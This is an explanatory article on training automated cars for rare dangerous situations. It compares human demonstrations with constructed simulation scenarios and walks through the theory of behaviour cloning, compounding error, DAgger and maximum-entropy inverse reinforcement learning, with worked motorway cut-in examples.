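# Rare dangerous situations in training: human demonstrations compared with constructed scenarios

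## What are demonstrations, constructed scenarios and rare safety-critical states?

Automated cars, robots and other physical agents often learn from recordings of people doing the same task. These recordings mostly show situations that competent people normally get into, so they contain almost no near-crashes or other emergencies. Developers can also train the agent on emergencies built in simulation, but these are limited to the ones somebody thought to build. Most research comparing the two sources concerns driving, and its results may not apply to other agents.

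In one difficult case, an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway when a slower car cuts in abruptly from the next lane, 20 metres ahead. The automated car has about two seconds to brake, swerve or accept a light collision. United Nations Regulation 157, which sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, contains a mathematical model of how a "competent and careful" driver would respond. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) gives the model's values. The modelled driver starts to notice the cut-in once the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then builds over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared.

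Suppose, with these values, that the other car holds a steady 72 km/h and the gap is 20 metres when the model driver starts to notice. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so 11.5 metres are gone before the brakes act, and the cars collide at a relative speed of about 14 km/h. With one more metre of gap, or a tenth of a second less delay, they would just have missed each other.

A *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. Here it includes the positions and speeds of both cars, the lane layout, and whether there is a lorry to the left. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, allows a policy to give either one action for each state or probabilities over several. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or other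 expert doing the task, as a sequence of states and actions. A *safety-critical state* is one from which a wrong or late action soon leads to serious harm. In this example, the first one occurs when the other car crosses the line, after ten quiet minutes.

Real recordings contain some cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues drew theirs from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads in six regions of the United States over two years. A filtered search of its database for dangerous cut-ins returned 685 events, including three crashes.

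### Two ways of teaching the car

The first way is to record human driving and learn from it. In *behaviour cloning*, the developer uses supervised learning to adjust the policy until its actions in the recorded states are close, on average, to the expert's. If the recordings include a cut-in at 20 metres, the policy learns to brake about as hard as that driver did. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, that the expert seems to pursue. It then trains a policy to earn as much of that reward as possible. From many hours of people keeping their distance and braking gently, an IRL method might infer how much drivers value clearance against comfort, and the policy would weigh the two when another car cuts in. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng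 and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000, partly on the ground that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) adds the practical reason that a reward for driving is difficult to write by hand, while examples of good driving are easy to get.

The second way is to build the cut-in. A *constructed scenario* is a situation that people or an algorithm set up on purpose, usually in simulation, to place the agent in a chosen kind of state. The developer puts a slower car in the next lane, scripts its move, and can then repeat the event at 15 or 25 metres, on a dry or wet road, with the left lane free or occupied. The developer still needs a source for the right response. One option is *human-in-the-loop simulation*, in which people act, intervene or judge outcomes, and the developer adjusts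 the agent to their responses. They may drive the simulated car through the cut-in themselves, pick the better of two attempts by the policy, or set a rule beforehand that the car should brake and keep its lane whenever something occupies the space beside it. Constructed scenarios can also be used without human participation, and they can overlap with demonstrations. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary recorded driving into photorealistic dangerous interactions and attaches a collision-avoidance manoeuvre to each, so that a planner can learn from a constructed scenario as if it were a demonstration.

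### Self-caused and externally caused states

A car can reach an unfamiliar state through its own fault or somebody else's. Suppose the automated car steers a few centimetres too far left, then a few more, until it straddles the lane line. The recorded drivers hardly ever did this, so the policy has almost no examples of how to get back, and its next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Researchers call this process compounding error. The car is now in a *self-caused state*, an unfamiliar state that the agent reaches through its own earlier errors. An *externally caused state* is a rare state that results from outside events, however well the car has driven up to then, such as another driver cutting in or running a red light.

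*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists covariate shift and the long tail of rare events as separate limits of imitation. *Covariate shift* is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters when it acts. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which reports an experiment in that driving simulator, attributes the shift to a mismatch between the training objective and the driving task. Training minimises error on states the expert visited, but when the learner drives, its own small errors take it to other states. Low error on recorded data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Rare events can be a problem even without such a mismatch. If the recorded drivers met cut-ins exactly as rarely as the automated car will, the data have the right proportions but still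 contain too few examples to learn from.

Self-caused states need a different remedy because they change whenever the policy changes, so a fixed archive cannot list them in advance. The natural remedy is to let the policy drive and correct it where it ends up. Xu and colleagues describe one such method, dataset aggregation (DAgger), in which the agent asks an expert for the right action in the states it has newly visited. More expert labels may not be necessary, though. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) identify a broad class of problems in which access to a simulator reduces the shift without further questions to the demonstrator.

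A policy that practises in ordinary simulated traffic will learn to hold its lane, but it may drive for a very long time before another car cuts in front of it. Somebody has to find cut-ins in recordings or build them. Built cut-ins don't give the policy practice in recovering from its own drift unless it also drives in those scenarios and makes its own mistakes. The policy's errors and a cut-in can also combine. If the car has crept too close to the traffic ahead, it has less room when another car cuts in, and a manoeuvre that it could otherwise have handled with light braking becomes dangerous.

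### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two engineers at the University of Michigan, argue that externally caused states suffer from a "curse of rarity", meaning that the events that matter for safety are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. They distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", the fact that a space of situations grows so fast with the number of variables that any amount of data becomes sparse in it. Driving has many variables, such as weather, road layout, the number of other road users and what each of them does. Deep learning has coped with very large spaces before, for instance in Go, but Liu and Feng hold that driving is harder because the important events are also extremely rare.

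Their mathematics concerns how a neural network learns. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of samples, computes how each one would change the network's parameters, and averages the results to get a gradient estimate. Some samples are critical and the rest are ordinary, and *p* is the share that are critical. If the contributions of the ordinary samples cancel out on average, they add only variance. An estimate that counts only the critical samples then points the same way on average as one that uses all the samples, but using all of them makes the variance at least 1/*p* times as large. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and reducing it to the same level takes about a million times as many samples.

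The result assumes the cancelling just described and also that a sample's squared contribution is independent of whether the sample is critical. In the *Nature Communications* version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) say that both assumptions mainly keep the theory simple and are not strictly required in practice. They illustrate the first with a model that learns to make background traffic behave dangerously in tests, a task for which quiet traffic does carry almost no information. But ordinary traffic teaches a policy that is learning to drive from nothing how to steer and keep its distance. The theorem probably best describes a car that already drives well and whose remaining faults occur in emergencies.

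In the 2022 version, Liu and Feng warn against collecting only crashes as critical data, because a policy trained without near-misses, in which the car escaped, sees penalties and never rewards. Even a recorded crash may begin with uneventful driving that belongs with the ordinary data. Simple reweighting is also not enough to correct the imbalance. Liu and Feng say the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks is often more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

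Recent figures also suggest that most driving data is uninformative. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) notes that most frames in a driving log show smooth lane keeping at nearly constant speed. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection from the automated-driving company Waymo. The recording car never moves in 20.44% of the recorded slices, and no other road user is within 10 metres in 30.39% of the opening frames.

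It is less certain how much the argument explains. In 2022 Liu and Feng claimed that rarity in high-dimensional environments is the "root cause" of the long-tail challenge, the industry's name for the seemingly endless supply of unlikely situations that a car must handle. The 2024 version calls rarity only the primary challenge and adds that the shape of the distribution, long tail or not, is not essential. Both versions argue from the theorem and from examples, and neither reports an experiment that separates rarity from other possible causes. The claim also largely doesn't apply to states that a policy causes itself, because these are common when the policy is badly trained. Liu and Feng acknowledge that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours and meet very few emergencies in that time. They take this as a reason to work on machines that reason better from ordinary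 experience. If such machines are built, the problem of rarity will look more like a weakness of current learning methods than a fixed property of driving.

### What each source leaves out

Until then, a developer has two imperfect sources. Demonstrations reflect how often events happen on real roads. They show how often cars cut in, at what gaps, and how people respond, but they largely miss the dangerous states. They also show what a good driver did, but not the slightly different action that would have ended badly. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) stresses this omission because two trajectories can look almost alike when only one of them is safe.

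Constructed scenarios reach the dangerous states, but they also reflect their builders' choices, some of which are easy to overlook. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) observes that simulated crashes often omit the emergency response of the people involved, which makes the collisions more aggressive than real ones. A car trained on such cut-ins learns to expect drivers who never brake or swerve back. Selection can have a similar effect even when every event is real. Olleja and colleagues analysed SHRP2 cut-ins that an earlier study had already filtered. That study had removed, among others, the events in which the driver steered away, a response that the regulation's braking-only models cannot produce. This was reasonable for testing those models, but a policy trained on the remaining events would have no examples of swerving.

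Comparing the two sources therefore means asking how far constructed scenarios can supply the dangerous states that demonstrations lack, and how far demonstrations can correct the scenario builder's assumptions about real traffic. A lower crash rate in the training scenarios would be weak evidence of a general skill, since the car may have learned only those scenarios. A better test would use kinds of cut-in the car has never trained on, and would also check that it still drives normally when nobody cuts in.

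## Why do demonstrations leave dangerous states out?

Recorded driving lacks externally caused emergencies mostly because they are so rare relative to the size of any archive. Suppose an archive holds 6.4 million ten-second recordings, nearly 18,000 hours of driving. An event that occurs in one recording in a million should appear in about 6.4 of them. For an event that occurs in one recording in a hundred million, the expected number is 0.064, and the chance that the archive contains no example is (1 − 0.00000001)^6,400,000, or about 94%.

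An event this rare still matters once many cars are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day drives 36 million ten-second stretches daily, so it would encounter the event about once every three days.

The calculation assumes that the recordings are independent of each other and that the recorded drivers meet the event as often as the automated car will. Both assumptions are probably optimistic. Recordings from the same cities, drivers and winters resemble each other, so rare events tend to cluster, which makes an archive more likely to have none. Skilled drivers also prevent many dangerous states. Someone who sees brake lights three cars ahead eases off early, and the recording shows a gentle slowdown where a worse driver would have had a near-crash. A developer who wants the policy to copy good driving also has a reason to delete bad driving, which removes some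 of the remaining near-crashes. If, for illustration, careful drivers prevent nine in ten of the one-in-a-million events and the developer deletes half of the rest, the expected number falls from 6.4 to 0.32, and the chance of having none rises to 73%. Early caution is still worth copying, since a policy that eases off early will get into fewer near-crashes, but the policy will have few examples of what to do when it notices the brake lights late.

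### How far more data helps

The expected number of examples grows in proportion to the number of recordings. For a 95% chance of at least one example of the one-in-a-hundred-million event, a developer needs about 300 million recordings, 47 times as many as before. A hundred examples would take about ten billion recordings. There are also many kinds of rare event. If there were a thousand, each this rare, the archive would contain examples of about 62 kinds, and an archive twice as large would contain examples of about 120.

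Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a general version of this problem in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, for a task with *S* possible states and a learner with *N* demonstrations. On average, the expert's chance of being in a state that the demonstrations never showed is at most *S*/*N*. A state with probability *p* is missing from all *N* demonstrations with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* to the expert's average chance of being in an unseen state. This product is largest when *p* is about 1/*N*, because much more common states are almost certainly in the demonstrations and much rarer ones hardly ever come up. Collecting more demonstrations therefore moves the problem to rarer events, which is real progress if all events are equally harmful but less so if the rarest ones are the worst.

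A policy may still handle an event that is missing from its demonstrations. For example, one that has learned to brake for slow traffic ahead may also brake when a car cuts in. Rajaraman and colleagues' theory treats states as unrelated to one another, but a neural network applies some of what it learns in one state to similar ones. The arithmetic shows that the developer can't count on having examples of an event, but not how badly the policy will do without them.

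### How one mistake can spoil the rest

A larger archive does less for self-caused states, and a short calculation shows how much compounding error can cost.

Let *e* be the chance that the policy chooses a wrong action at any one step, measured in states that the expert visits. Let *T* be the horizon, the number of steps in the task. With ten decisions a second, *T* = 100 covers ten seconds. Each step that the car spends off course costs 1. In the worst case, the car never gets back after its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T*, one at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and one at the last step costs 1. Each has a probability of at most *e*, so the expected cost is at most

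*e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2.

For *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this is 5.05. If the car recovered at once, each mistake would last one step and the total would be *eT* = 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps raises the total to 20.1 without recovery, but only to 0.2 with immediate recovery. Rajaraman and colleagues give a slightly sharper sum, in which the first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1). For *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, it comes to 4.89. At these values, the car makes no mistake in about nine drives out of ten, and in the remaining one it is off course for about half of the time.

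A low error rate on recordings can also hide a serious fault. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light, driven by a policy that receives its own previous action as an input. People who are braking are nearly always still braking a tenth of a second later, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy that relies on this will at some point brake by mistake, then keep braking because it has just braked. If drivers change pedals once in 200 steps, a policy that always repeats the last action matches 99.5% of the recording without any skill at driving. Some researchers call this fault causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its inputs, and that the underlying problem is too little data or a policy that cannot fully represent the expert.

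### What the theorems establish

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the quadratic bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, a policy with error rate *e* on the expert's states has a total penalty at most *T*²*e* higher than the expert's. In the example, this is 10, about twice the figure derived above. They also note that the bound is tight, since on some problems the extra penalty grows with the square of the horizon.

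This bound takes the error rate as given, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could learn more from the same recordings. Ross and Bagnell's example doesn't answer this question. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves it perfectly after one demonstration, so they built harder tasks. Every learning algorithm falls short of the expert by at least a constant times *ST*²/*N* on at least one of these tasks. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead, and the tasks are arranged so that a wrong guess there loses a lot of reward.

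The lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action as it practises, as long as it gets only *N* episodes. Behaviour cloning achieves the same order of error when the expert always acts the same way in the same state, so asking does not improve the order of error in the worst case. Knowing how the world responds to each action does help. With that knowledge, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert in recorded states and uses a statistical matching method in the others. Its error grows with *T*^1.5 or more slowly, depending on which of two bounds applies. A developer with an accurate simulator has something close to this knowledge.

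The setting of these results is harsh, because what the learner finds out at step 3 is of no use at step 80, even in the same state. Most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this removes much of the horizon penalty under certain conditions. The learner chooses among *M* candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and *M* does not grow with the horizon. The total reward for an episode lies between 0 and *R*. Training minimises the log loss, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to the action that the expert took. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the policy falls short of the expert by at most

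8*R* ln(2*M*/*δ*)/*N*.

The formula does not include the horizon *T* directly, but *R* can depend on it. If the reward is 1 for arriving without a crash and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1 however long the drive is. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, *R* equals *T*, so the shortfall grows linearly with *T*.

The proof compares whole drives. If the expert and the policy start in the same state, they pass through identical states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere along the drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it, with no covariate shift. Training with the log loss reduces this chance at a rate of about 1/*N*, and a disagreement can worsen the outcome by at most *R*. The older analysis multiplied the error at a single step by *T* to cover the whole drive, a factor that the new analysis avoids.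 The car leaves the expert's path less often, but the new analysis doesn't make the policy any better at recovering when it does.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. Their experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which another network can probably represent well. Human drivers meet the conditions less well, because they may brake early one day and late the next in the same state. For such experts, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only with 1/√*N*, and if every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

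### Continuous actions

Steering and braking add another difficulty because they are continuous actions, which a driver can vary by any amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a policy's error when it acts can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's recordings. In their main theorem, the learner can reduce its error on the recordings to a small *ε*, but its error when it acts for *T* steps is at least a constant times 1.05^*T* × *ε*, up to a ceiling. For *T* = 100, 1.05^*T* is about 130.

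The theorem covers any algorithm that learns from recordings alone and produces a simple policy. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state, doesn't depend on the past, and has the same randomness, if any, in every state. The algorithm has no exact model of how the system responds to its actions. Disturbances to the system die out both without any control and when the expert is in control.

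In a one-dimensional example, let *x* be the car's distance from the expert's path. Without correction, *x* becomes either 1.05*x* or −1.05*x* at the next step, and the recordings cannot show which, because the expert never leaves *x* = 0. The policy corrects by adding *kx*, so it multiplies the error by either 1.05 + *k* or −1.05 + *k*. No choice of *k* makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. With *k* = −1.05, the policy removes the error completely in the first case and more than doubles it at every step in the second. With *k* = 0, an error of one centimetre grows to 1.3 metres in 100 steps in either case.

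This toy system is unstable without control, but for their main theorem Simchowitz and colleagues use pairs of systems that are stable without it. The policy's mistaken corrections make one system in each pair unstable. A policy that did nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. When they trained a behaviour-cloning policy on such a system, its error on held-back recordings fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. They also prove a harsher result for systems that are unstable without control. For these systems, the factor can be 2^*T*, about a thousand after ten steps, for every algorithm that learns only from the recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces.

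More recordings don't help much against exponential error growth. If the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, halving *ε* lets the car drive only about 14 more steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten steps a second, before its error reaches the same size. Halving *ε* can also take many more demonstrations. In the theorem, *ε* shrinks as *N*^(−*s*/*k*), where *k* is here the number of dimensions of the function to be learned and *s* measures its smoothness. With *k* = 10 and *s* = 2, halving *ε* takes 32 times as many demonstrations.

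One theorem's penalty vanishes and the other's grows exponentially, but both can be true because they measure the learning error differently. Foster and colleagues' result depends on how often the policy picks exactly the same action as the expert, which is a sensible measure when the choice is between brake and throttle. With a steering wheel, a well-trained policy might choose 2.013 degrees where the expert chose 2.010. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, on a simple class of functions, a learner can bring the typical distance between its action and the expert's down to about 1/*N* while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. By Foster and colleagues' measure, such a policy disagrees with the expert at the first step of every drive. Their theorem still holds, but it limits the loss only to an amount the policy could never exceed anyway. Rounding all steering angles to the nearest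 degree would restore exact matches, but the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially.

Each theorem therefore holds for its own kind of task. Neither gives a growth rate for a real car, because finding one would require measurements on cars. The exponential result is an existence proof, and errors may grow much more slowly for a particular vehicle on a particular road.

### Remedies that still rely on the expert

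Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger to avoid the quadratic growth. The expert drives first, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. The developer adds these labelled states to the earlier data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can also drive part of the time, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert drives only in the first round, often works best.

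DAgger's guarantee depends on *u*, the largest extra cost one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most *uTe* plus a constant, where *e* is now the error rate on the states the learner visits during training. If a driver can correct a drift within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows linearly with the horizon *T*. But *u* is about as large as *T* if one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, and the bound then grows quadratically again.

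Spencer and colleagues note that DAgger requires a human expert to give precise controls quickly without feeling their effect on the vehicle. It also requires letting an unfinished policy drive, which is hard to justify on a public road.

A developer can instead disturb the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study a simple way to do this, called noise injection. The equipment adds a small random amount to each of the expert's actions but records the action the expert intended. The vehicle wanders a little, and the data then include the expert's corrections. Because the disturbances enter through the same controls as the policy's future mistakes, they push the vehicle furthest in the directions in which mistakes would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections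 where the policy will most need them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, when half of the recordings are disturbed and half are clean, the policy's squared error in action is at most proportional to *T* times its squared error on the recordings. They assume that the system and the policies respond smoothly and that the expert's control damps disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's data spread widely enough around the usual path. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot, a single round of noise injection did about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed badly and produced poor data. Performance collapsed when the recordings were labelled with the disturbed action instead of the intended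 one. The experts in these tests were all pre-trained policies, so the results don't show how a human driver would cope with a steering wheel that adds random movements.

*Action chunking* changes the policy, not the recordings. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without checking the state in between. In Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem, the error grows because the policy keeps reacting wrongly to its own deviations. A policy that reacts less often gives a stable system time to damp them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the system is stable without feedback, fairly short chunks are enough to keep the error from growing with the horizon. The policy must execute the chunk, not just predict it. In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer sequences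 had only a small and passing effect.

Without that stability, chunking does harm, and the harm was severe on the simulated running robot. Robot arms often have this stability because a low-level controller moves the arm to each target position and holds it there. A car that is drifting out of its lane does not return if the steering is held still. At 108 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves it sideways about half a metre per second. A policy that outputs a target path for a separate controller to follow may make a car behave more like the robot arm, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include cars.

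### When each remedy is enough

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy one, the policy class contains the expert's policy, as Foster and colleagues also assume. Enough recordings then bring the error close to zero, so behaviour cloning suffices. Spencer and colleagues found that all the common imitation learning benchmarks they examined fell into this regime, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method copes with compounding error on the road.

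In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy cannot match the expert perfectly, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the policy will reach. If human drivers straddle the lane line in one step out of 10,000 and the policy does so in one out of 500, the policy is in that state 20 times as often. Let *C* be the largest such ratio across all states. The cost of behaviour cloning then exceeds the expert's by at most *TCue*, or *T*²*e* if that is smaller. With *C* = 20, *u* = 1 and the earlier values of *e* and *T*, the limit is 2, compared with 10 from the general bound.

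Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE to reduce this further. A developer runs the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then adjusts the training loss on the old recordings to match, for example by giving more weight to the few moments in which a human driver straddled the line. Under suitable assumptions, the performance gap between the policy and the expert is again of the order of *eT*, without querying the expert again. Noise injection can help a task meet these assumptions, since it makes the expert visit states he or she would normally avoid.

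In the hard regime, the policy cannot match the expert and reaches states that the expert never visits. If no recorded driver faced the wrong way on a motorway, there is no recording of that state to give more weight to, and *C* is infinite. Spencer and colleagues conclude that in this regime only repeated access to the expert, as in DAgger, avoids quadratic growth in error. They speculate that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. Driving probably contains both kinds of state. People drift over lane lines often enough for a large archive to show it, but they almost never demonstrate how to get out of a spin.

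Action chunking doesn't belong to any one regime, because it depends on how the vehicle responds and not on which states the expert visited.

### Do the remedies reach a cut-in?

All of these methods target states caused by the system's own actions, but another driver causes a cut-in. Suppose a developer runs DAgger in ordinary traffic for 10,000 hours, with an expert labelling throughout. This gives 3.6 million ten-second stretches. If an event occurs in one stretch in a hundred million, the expected number of events is 0.036, so even an expert who knows exactly what to do will probably never get to label one.

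Reweighting the recordings does no better. If the policy drives in the same traffic as the recorded drivers and in a similar way, both meet cut-ins about equally often. The ratio of the two frequencies is then close to 1, and ALICE has no shift to correct. If the archive holds six dangerous cut-ins, they keep roughly the small weight they already had. A developer can give them more weight because they are dangerous, but that is a judgement about harm, and it adds no new examples.

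Noise injection disturbs the expert's car but not the car in the next lane. It may help a little when the two kinds of state occur together, because a disturbed expert will sometimes be too close to the traffic ahead when another car moves over, and the recording will show how to respond with less room. Action chunking can make a cut-in worse. In the earlier motorway example, the gap was 20 metres and shrank by 10 metres every second. If the policy has just begun a half-second chunk, the gap can shrink by up to 5 metres before the policy responds to the other car.

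Foster and colleagues' guarantee is also too loose for events this rare. In the most favourable case, the learner chooses between only two candidate policies, the reward is 1 for a drive without a crash, and the archive holds 6.4 million recordings. At 95% confidence, the formula still allows one extra crash in about 180,000 recordings, which is more than 500 times as frequent as the one-in-a-hundred-million event. If the two policies differ only in how they handle that event, there is a 94% chance that the archive contains no recording that distinguishes them.

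DAgger and noise injection become useful for handling cut-ins once a developer adds cut-ins to the training scenarios. The developer can place one in a simulator, let the policy respond, and ask an expert to label the states that follow. The policy then practices recovering from its own mistakes during the emergency, such as braking too late and then steering too hard. The developer can also create a cut-in by editing a driving log. A reward inferred from ordinary driving might also help the policy choose between braking and swerving in a state that nobody recorded, if the reward is still correct in that state.

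## What can a reward inferred from demonstrations say about situations nobody demonstrated?

Suppose the recordings contain thousands of hours of people following other cars on dry roads at gaps of 30 to 60 metres, but no car cutting in 20 metres ahead in the rain. A behaviour-cloned policy facing that cut-in has to choose an action based on how the situation resembles the recorded ones. An IRL method may have inferred from the same recordings how drivers weigh speed and comfort against clearance. A planner can apply that reward to the wet cut-in, simulate several responses and choose the one with the highest total reward. The right braking force may not appear in the recordings, but the planner can work it out from the reward and how well tyres grip a wet road.

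The best argument for IRL is that a learned reward may apply in situations nobody demonstrated, because what people want from a drive changes less from one situation to the next than what they do with the pedals. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* adds that the reward may even carry over to a different robot with a similar task. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) reports a common belief that a reward is a more robust and transferable definition of a task than a policy, but it also notes that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

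Some evidence for transfer comes from real roads, but it concerns routes rather than emergencies. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and learned one set of weights for all destinations from a fifth of the usable trips. On the other 7,403 trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Those trips were new, but they consisted of familiar kinds of road and turn. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes such transfer as possible between scenarios with the same feature representation, but a collision is a feature that ordinary trips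 don't have.

### How maximum-entropy IRL works

Ziebart and colleagues' method starts with a list of features, which the developer chooses. Each possible drive gets a total for each feature, written together as *f*, and the reward is a weighted sum of these totals:

*R* = *w*·*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

The algorithm has to find the weights *w*. To connect them to behaviour, it assumes that people choose better drives more often, but not always:

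*P*(drive) = exp(*R*)/*Z*.

Here *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the drives possible in the model, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two drives with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely. Of the many probability distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, this one is the most random (it has the maximum entropy), so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match them.

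The formula is exact only if each action has a predictable result. For other tasks, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption is more plausible for a taxi driver choosing a route than for a driver who can't tell whether a neighbouring car will swerve back.

The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. If *f̄* is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations, their average log-probability is

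*L*(*w*) = *w*·*f̄* − log *Z*.

A small increase in the weight *w*ᵢ raises the first term at the rate *f̄*ᵢ. It raises log *Z* at a rate equal to the sum of *f*ᵢ exp(*R*) over all drives, divided by *Z*. Since exp(*R*)/*Z* is the probability of a drive, this second rate is simply the average of *f*ᵢ that the current model predicts. The gradient for each weight is therefore

demonstrated total of the feature − total expected under the current model.

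The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if they contain less. The model then makes new predictions, and the process repeats. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that *L* is concave, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower peak.

### A cut-in without recorded collisions

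In this example, a vehicle cuts in but leaves enough room to brake, and the model allows three responses. The numbers below are invented. Speed is the average during the event, as a share of the original speed, and braking force is a share of the maximum.

| Response | Speed | Braking force | Collision | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early and gently | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 80% |
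| Brake late and hard | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 20% |
| Do not brake | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With all weights at zero, each response has a probability of one third. The model predicts averages of 0.8 for speed, 0.4 for braking and 0.33 for collisions, while the demonstrations average 0.76, 0.42 and 0, so the gradients are −0.04, +0.02 and −0.33. The first update therefore gives speed a small negative weight and braking a small positive one, because a third of the modelled drivers don't brake at all.

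As the collision weight falls, that third response becomes unlikely, and the comparison is mostly between the two ways of braking. If they are equally likely, the model predicts 0.7 for speed and 0.6 for braking, and the gradients become +0.06 and −0.18. The algorithm now learns something sensible, that drivers prefer to keep their speed and brake gently.

No finite collision weight is the best fit. The gradient for this weight is zero minus the modelled probability of a collision, so it is negative for every finite weight, and the weight keeps falling, though more and more slowly. With the other two weights at zero, a collision weight of −5 gives a collision probability of 0.3%, and a weight of −10 gives 0.002%.

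The usual fix is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights. Ziebart and colleagues describe a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, whose strength depends on how uncertain the feature's average is. In the example, the weight stops falling when the modelled collision probability equals the strength of the penalty. A strength of 0.01 gives a weight of −3.9, and a strength of 0.001 gives −6.2.

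One reasonable choice for the strength is the highest collision rate that is plausible given the data. With 300 collision-free recordings, that rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The larger archive therefore moves the weight from −3.9 to −6.2, so the weight depends on how many recordings the developer had, not on how much harm a collision does.

This matters when every option is bad. In the earlier motorway example, a competent driver who brakes still hits the other car at about 14 km/h. Suppose the car could instead swerve left, with a 50% chance of hitting a lorry at high speed. If the collision feature is 1 for any contact, its value is 1 for braking and 0.5 on average for swerving. A strongly negative weight on that feature therefore makes the planner swerve.

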